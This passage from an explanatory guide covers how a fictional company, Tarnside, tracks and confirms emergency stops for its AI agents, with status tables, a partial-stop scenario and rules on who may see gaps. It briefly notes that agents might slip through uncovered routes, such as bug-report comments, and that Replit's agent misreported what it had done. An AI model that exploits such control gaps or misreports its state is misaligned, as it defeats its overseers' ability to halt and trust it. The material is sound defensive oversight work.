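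The same caution applies to the other 20. A documented stop button is a claim by the maker, like Boeing's picture of the alert, and the customer's version or settings may differ. Tarnside could record the index's "None found" as "unknown", "None" as "not implemented", and a documented stop as "built but untested" until Tarnside has tried it.

### A status record

Tarnside can keep one record for each stop, with eight entries:

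1. Scope: the agent, mission, tool or other part of the system that the stop covers.
2. Implementation status: not implemented, built but untested, operational, degraded or unknown.
3. Activation status: idle, requested, partly confirmed, confirmed or failed.
4. Paths covered and not covered: the routes to an effect that the stop blocks, and those it is known to miss.
5. Last test and result: what the test tried, when, and what happened. "Passed" alone isn't enough, as Boeing's 2015 test shows.
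6. Expiry of the evidence: the date or the change after which the test no longer counts.
7. Owner: one named person who has to repair and test the stop. A team can too easily leave it to one another.
8. Broader stop to use meanwhile: what the person on duty should press if this stop is missing or fails.

The expiry date depends on how often stops break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens to a stop once a year on average, at random times. If it passed its last test $t$ days ago, the chance that it has broken since is

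$$1 - e^{-t/365}.$$

That is about 4% after two weeks and 22% after 90 days. A drill every three months is therefore too infrequent to show that the software still works, though it may be enough for people to practise making decisions. Tarnside could run automatic tests on its test system every Sunday night and treat each result as valid for 14 days, so that one missed test doesn't leave it without a valid result. The results apply to the live system only if both systems have the same code and settings.

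Evidence should also expire when someone changes a part that the stop relies on, even if the test was yesterday. The supplier's July 2015 repair was such a change.

### Seven stops at the second stage

Suppose Tarnside has reached the second stage of its introduction plan, in which agents send e-mails and make limited payments while staff still release all software. The two tables show the records as of the morning of Monday, November 9. The e-mail and payment tools have working tool stops but the code tool doesn't, so the tools need separate rows, as do the two kinds of spending.

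| Stop | Implementation and activation status | Paths covered | Paths not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (global) | Operational; idle | All agents, credentials, queues and gateways | Payments and messages past their commit points |
| One agent | Operational; idle | The agent's calls, credentials and restarts | Sub-agents and jobs it has already queued |
| One mission | Operational; idle | Eight enforcement points, including the payment queue | Payments and messages past their commit points |
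| One tool: e-mail, payment | Operational; idle | Calls through the mail and payment gateways | E-mails that the code tool sends by itself |
| One tool: code | Built but untested; idle | Meant to cover every call to the code tool | Not known before the first test |
| Communication | Degraded; idle | E-mail, internal messages, shared files | Comments on bug reports |
| Spending: computing | Operational; idle | Model calls from all ten harnesses | Rent for the server |
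| Spending: purchases and payments | Unknown; idle | Refunds and supplier payments, at the last test | Not known since the ledger changed |
| Deployment | Not implemented; no activation status | None | All releases |

The deployment stop has no activation status because "idle" would suggest that it is ready for use.

| Stop | Last test and result | Evidence expires | Owner | Broader stop meanwhile |
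|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (global) | November 8, passed | November 22 | Operations manager | None; the bank and the cloud firm can block from outside |
| One agent | November 8, passed for all ten | November 22 | Head of support | Mission stop |
| One mission | November 8, passed for all three | November 22 | Operations manager | Global stop |
| One tool: e-mail, payment | November 8, passed | November 22 | Accounts clerk | Global stop |
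| One tool: code | Never tested | No evidence yet | Maintenance engineer | Global stop |
| Communication | November 8, failed: a test message reached an outside address through a bug report | After repair and a new test | Head of support | Global stop |
| Spending: computing | November 8, passed | November 22 | Maintenance engineer | Global stop |
| Spending: purchases and payments | November 1, passed; the test on November 8 crashed | Expired on November 5, when an engineer updated the ledger | Accounts clerk | Payment tool stop |
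| Deployment | No stop to test; on November 8 the pipeline refused a test release by an agent | November 22, for the refusal | Maintenance engineer | Global stop; staff can also hold their own releases |

Four rows have a status other than "operational", but only two of them are urgent, because the plan doesn't require the code tool stop or the deployment stop until the third stage. The missing deployment stop is acceptable as long as no agent can publish anything, and the claim that none can needs a current test just as much as a stop does.

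Tarnside needs both the communication stop and the payment limit now. Until someone repairs the communication stop, Tarnside can withdraw the agents' permission to comment on bug reports, which the stop fails to cover. The payment limit should cut off spending automatically, whereas the payment tool stop works only if a person notices a problem and presses it. The payment tool stop is therefore a reasonable substitute during office hours, but at night agents' payments should wait until morning.

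People learn to ignore warnings when a control room shows too many of them. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Tarnside's main screen should therefore show the two urgent problems at the top and put stops marked "not implemented, not needed yet" in a less prominent list. That list should stay visible because a manager who wants to freeze releases has to see that no such stop exists.

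### Rules for buttons, calls and summaries

A screen must not show a button that appears to work for a stop that does not exist. Tarnside's screen should show plain text instead of a red "Stop releases" button: "Deployment stop: not implemented. Staff make all releases. To hold one, call the maintenance engineer." A greyed-out button is a poor compromise because people often take grey to mean "temporarily unavailable" and keep trying.

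Programs can be misled in the same way as people. Developers often write placeholders for functions they plan to build later, and a placeholder may report success even though it does nothing. If Tarnside's fraud monitor calls such a placeholder to freeze releases, it will log the freeze as done. A call to an absent stop must return an explicit "not implemented" error and the name of the broader stop. Web services have a standard code for this error, 501. Another code, 202, means that the service has accepted a request but hasn't finished it. A stop that has only just started should return 202 or something like it, because the activity it is meant to stop may still be running.

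The monitor also has to act on the error, because an error that is only logged is little better than a false report of success. At Tarnside, the monitor would page the person on duty, who decides whether to use the global stop.

If a test is missing, out of date or unreadable, the status becomes "unknown". No one should keep the old "operational" status just because nothing seems to have changed. Any staff member may lower a status if they have doubts, but only a successful test can raise it. This makes a mistaken entry more likely to cause an unnecessary test than a failed stop.

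A summary can't be better than its weakest required part:

$$\text{operational}(\text{stop}) \iff \text{every required part is operational}.$$

Reporting a stop's status as a percentage can hide a serious gap. If the communication stop blocks three of four routes, "75% operational" makes it sound only slightly weakened, but an agent can still send any message through the fourth route. When staff know that one part is broken and the others work, the stop is labelled "degraded" and the screen shows which part is broken. When staff have no current evidence that a part works, the whole stop is labelled "unknown". If both apply, "unknown" is the better label, because more parts may be broken than staff have found.

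The communication stop has a gap because agents can still comment on bug reports through the code tool. The global stop remains operational because it revokes every agent's access to that tool, so a complete communication stop isn't required. The person who decides that a part isn't required should write down what else blocks the paths it was meant to block.

Finally, confirmation that an agent has stopped comes from ordinary software at the enforcement points and from outside records such as the bank's, not from the agent itself. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't recover his data, and an agent can be just as wrong about whether it has stopped. Its report may help staff clean up, but it never changes a status. The same applies to reports from an agent that checks other agents.

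Even that software has to confirm that the stop took effect. A payment gateway that replies "stop received" confirms only that the command arrived, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. For a better confirmation, the gateway applies the block, then a test program sends a harmless payment request with the mission's label and checks that the gateway refuses it. This test is the closest software equivalent to looking at the valve, and it takes a fraction of a second.

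### Seven replies out of eight

Suppose the clerk at Tarnside stops the invoice mission at 15:40 because the agents are paying the wrong suppliers. Twelve payments of up to £500 each are waiting for the 16:00 batch. The stop has to take effect at eight enforcement points: the credential service, the job queue, the payment queue, the payment gateway, the mail gateway, the internal message service, the shared file store and the supervisor that restarts agents.

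| Time | What happens | Activation status |
|---|---|---|
| 15:40:00 | The clerk presses the button, and the controller sends the stop to all eight points | Requested, 0 of 8 |
| 15:40:02 | Five points apply the block and refuse a test request | Partly confirmed, 5 of 8 |
| 15:40:06 | Two more do the same | Partly confirmed, 7 of 8 |
| 15:40:10 | The payment queue still hasn't replied, and the controller sounds an alarm and keeps retrying | Partly confirmed, 7 of 8 |

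Seven of eight is 87.5%, and a progress bar would be nearly full. But the missing reply is from the queue that holds all 12 payments. In this example the queue sends its batch directly to the bank, so the block at the payment gateway won't catch it. The clerk should see something like this:

```
INVOICE MISSION STOP: PARTLY CONFIRMED (7 of 8)

Not confirmed:  Payment queue. No reply for 10 seconds.
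Still possible: 12 supplier payments, up to £6,000 in total, at 16:00.
Do now:         Phone the bank and ask it to hold the 16:00 batch.
                The global stop uses the same connection to this
                queue and may not reach it either.
Confirmed:      7 points (open list)
```

The screen first shows what could still go wrong, because the clerk can do nothing useful with the seven confirmations. It also gives no reason why the queue hasn't responded. The queue may have crashed, in which case nothing will go out, or it may be working normally but disconnected from the controller. Until somebody knows which, the clerk has to assume the queue is still working.

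The record for the mission stop lists the global stop as the next step, which would be bad advice here because a broader stop helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed. The controller can identify which point isn't responding, so it can check whether the global stop reaches that point by another route. If it doesn't, the controller can show the outside contact instead.

At 15:47 the bank agrees to hold the batch. The clerk adds a note but leaves the status at "partly confirmed", because the bank's promise protects the money but doesn't show whether the queue has stopped. An engineer repairs the connection at 15:52. The queue then holds the 12 payments and rejects a test request, which brings the confirmations to eight of eight.

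The status changes to "confirmed" a little later, after the controller has checked that the mission has no work in transit or pending. If the queue had reported that it couldn't apply the stop, or had not responded by the 15:55 deadline, the status would have become "failed". The other seven blocks would have remained in force, since a failed stop is no reason to lift the blocks that work.

The mission stop's implementation status changes to "degraded" at 15:40:10, when the clerk's queue has gone 10 seconds without replying. The test on November 8 had passed, but a real failure outweighs it. The status stays "degraded" until an engineer has found the cause and a new test has succeeded.

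### Does a list of gaps help attackers?

A complete record of missing stops would help a thief. It would show, for example, that the communication stop doesn't block comments on bug reports and that nobody has tested the payment limit since the update. An agent that could read the record might also use a route the stops don't cover, either to follow a planted instruction or to find another way to finish its task.

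This is a good reason to restrict who can read the record. It isn't a reason to falsify it. Tarnside can give different readers different amounts of information, all of it true:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Staff on duty and owners of stops | The complete record |
| Other staff | Which stop to use for which problem, and whom to call |
| Business customers | The stops that protect their own data and money, with the date of the last test |
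| Agents | Only the refusal when a stop blocks one of their calls |
| The public | That Tarnside doesn't publish details of its stops |

Tarnside should give strangers the same answer about every stop, whether or not it exists. If it answered questions about its working stops and declined to discuss the others, each refusal would reveal a missing stop. The software can follow the same rule by checking whether a caller is authorized before looking up the stop's status. Unauthorized callers then always get "access denied", and only authorized callers can get "not implemented".

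A false entry meant as a bluff, like a dummy security camera, is likely to fool attackers for less time than it fools the staff who depend on the stop. An attacker can quietly try a route and learn within minutes that nothing blocks it, while staff usually find out when they press the button during an emergency.

Withholding the truth from those people can be just as harmful. Boeing's unsent notice contained nothing false, but the pilots who would have read a dark display as good news never received it. A useful test for Tarnside is whether a reader would act differently if they knew about the gap. A duty manager would press another button and a large customer might ask for lower payment limits, so they need to know about it, but a curious member of the public doesn't.

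California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, similarly combines honesty and secrecy. Developers of these models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

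It also allows developers to redact parts of the documents they must publish, for example to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to build a stop, and it doesn't apply to a company like Tarnside. But a large developer could break the law by falsely claiming to have built an emergency shutdown described in its safety framework, while a marked redaction in the published text could be legal.
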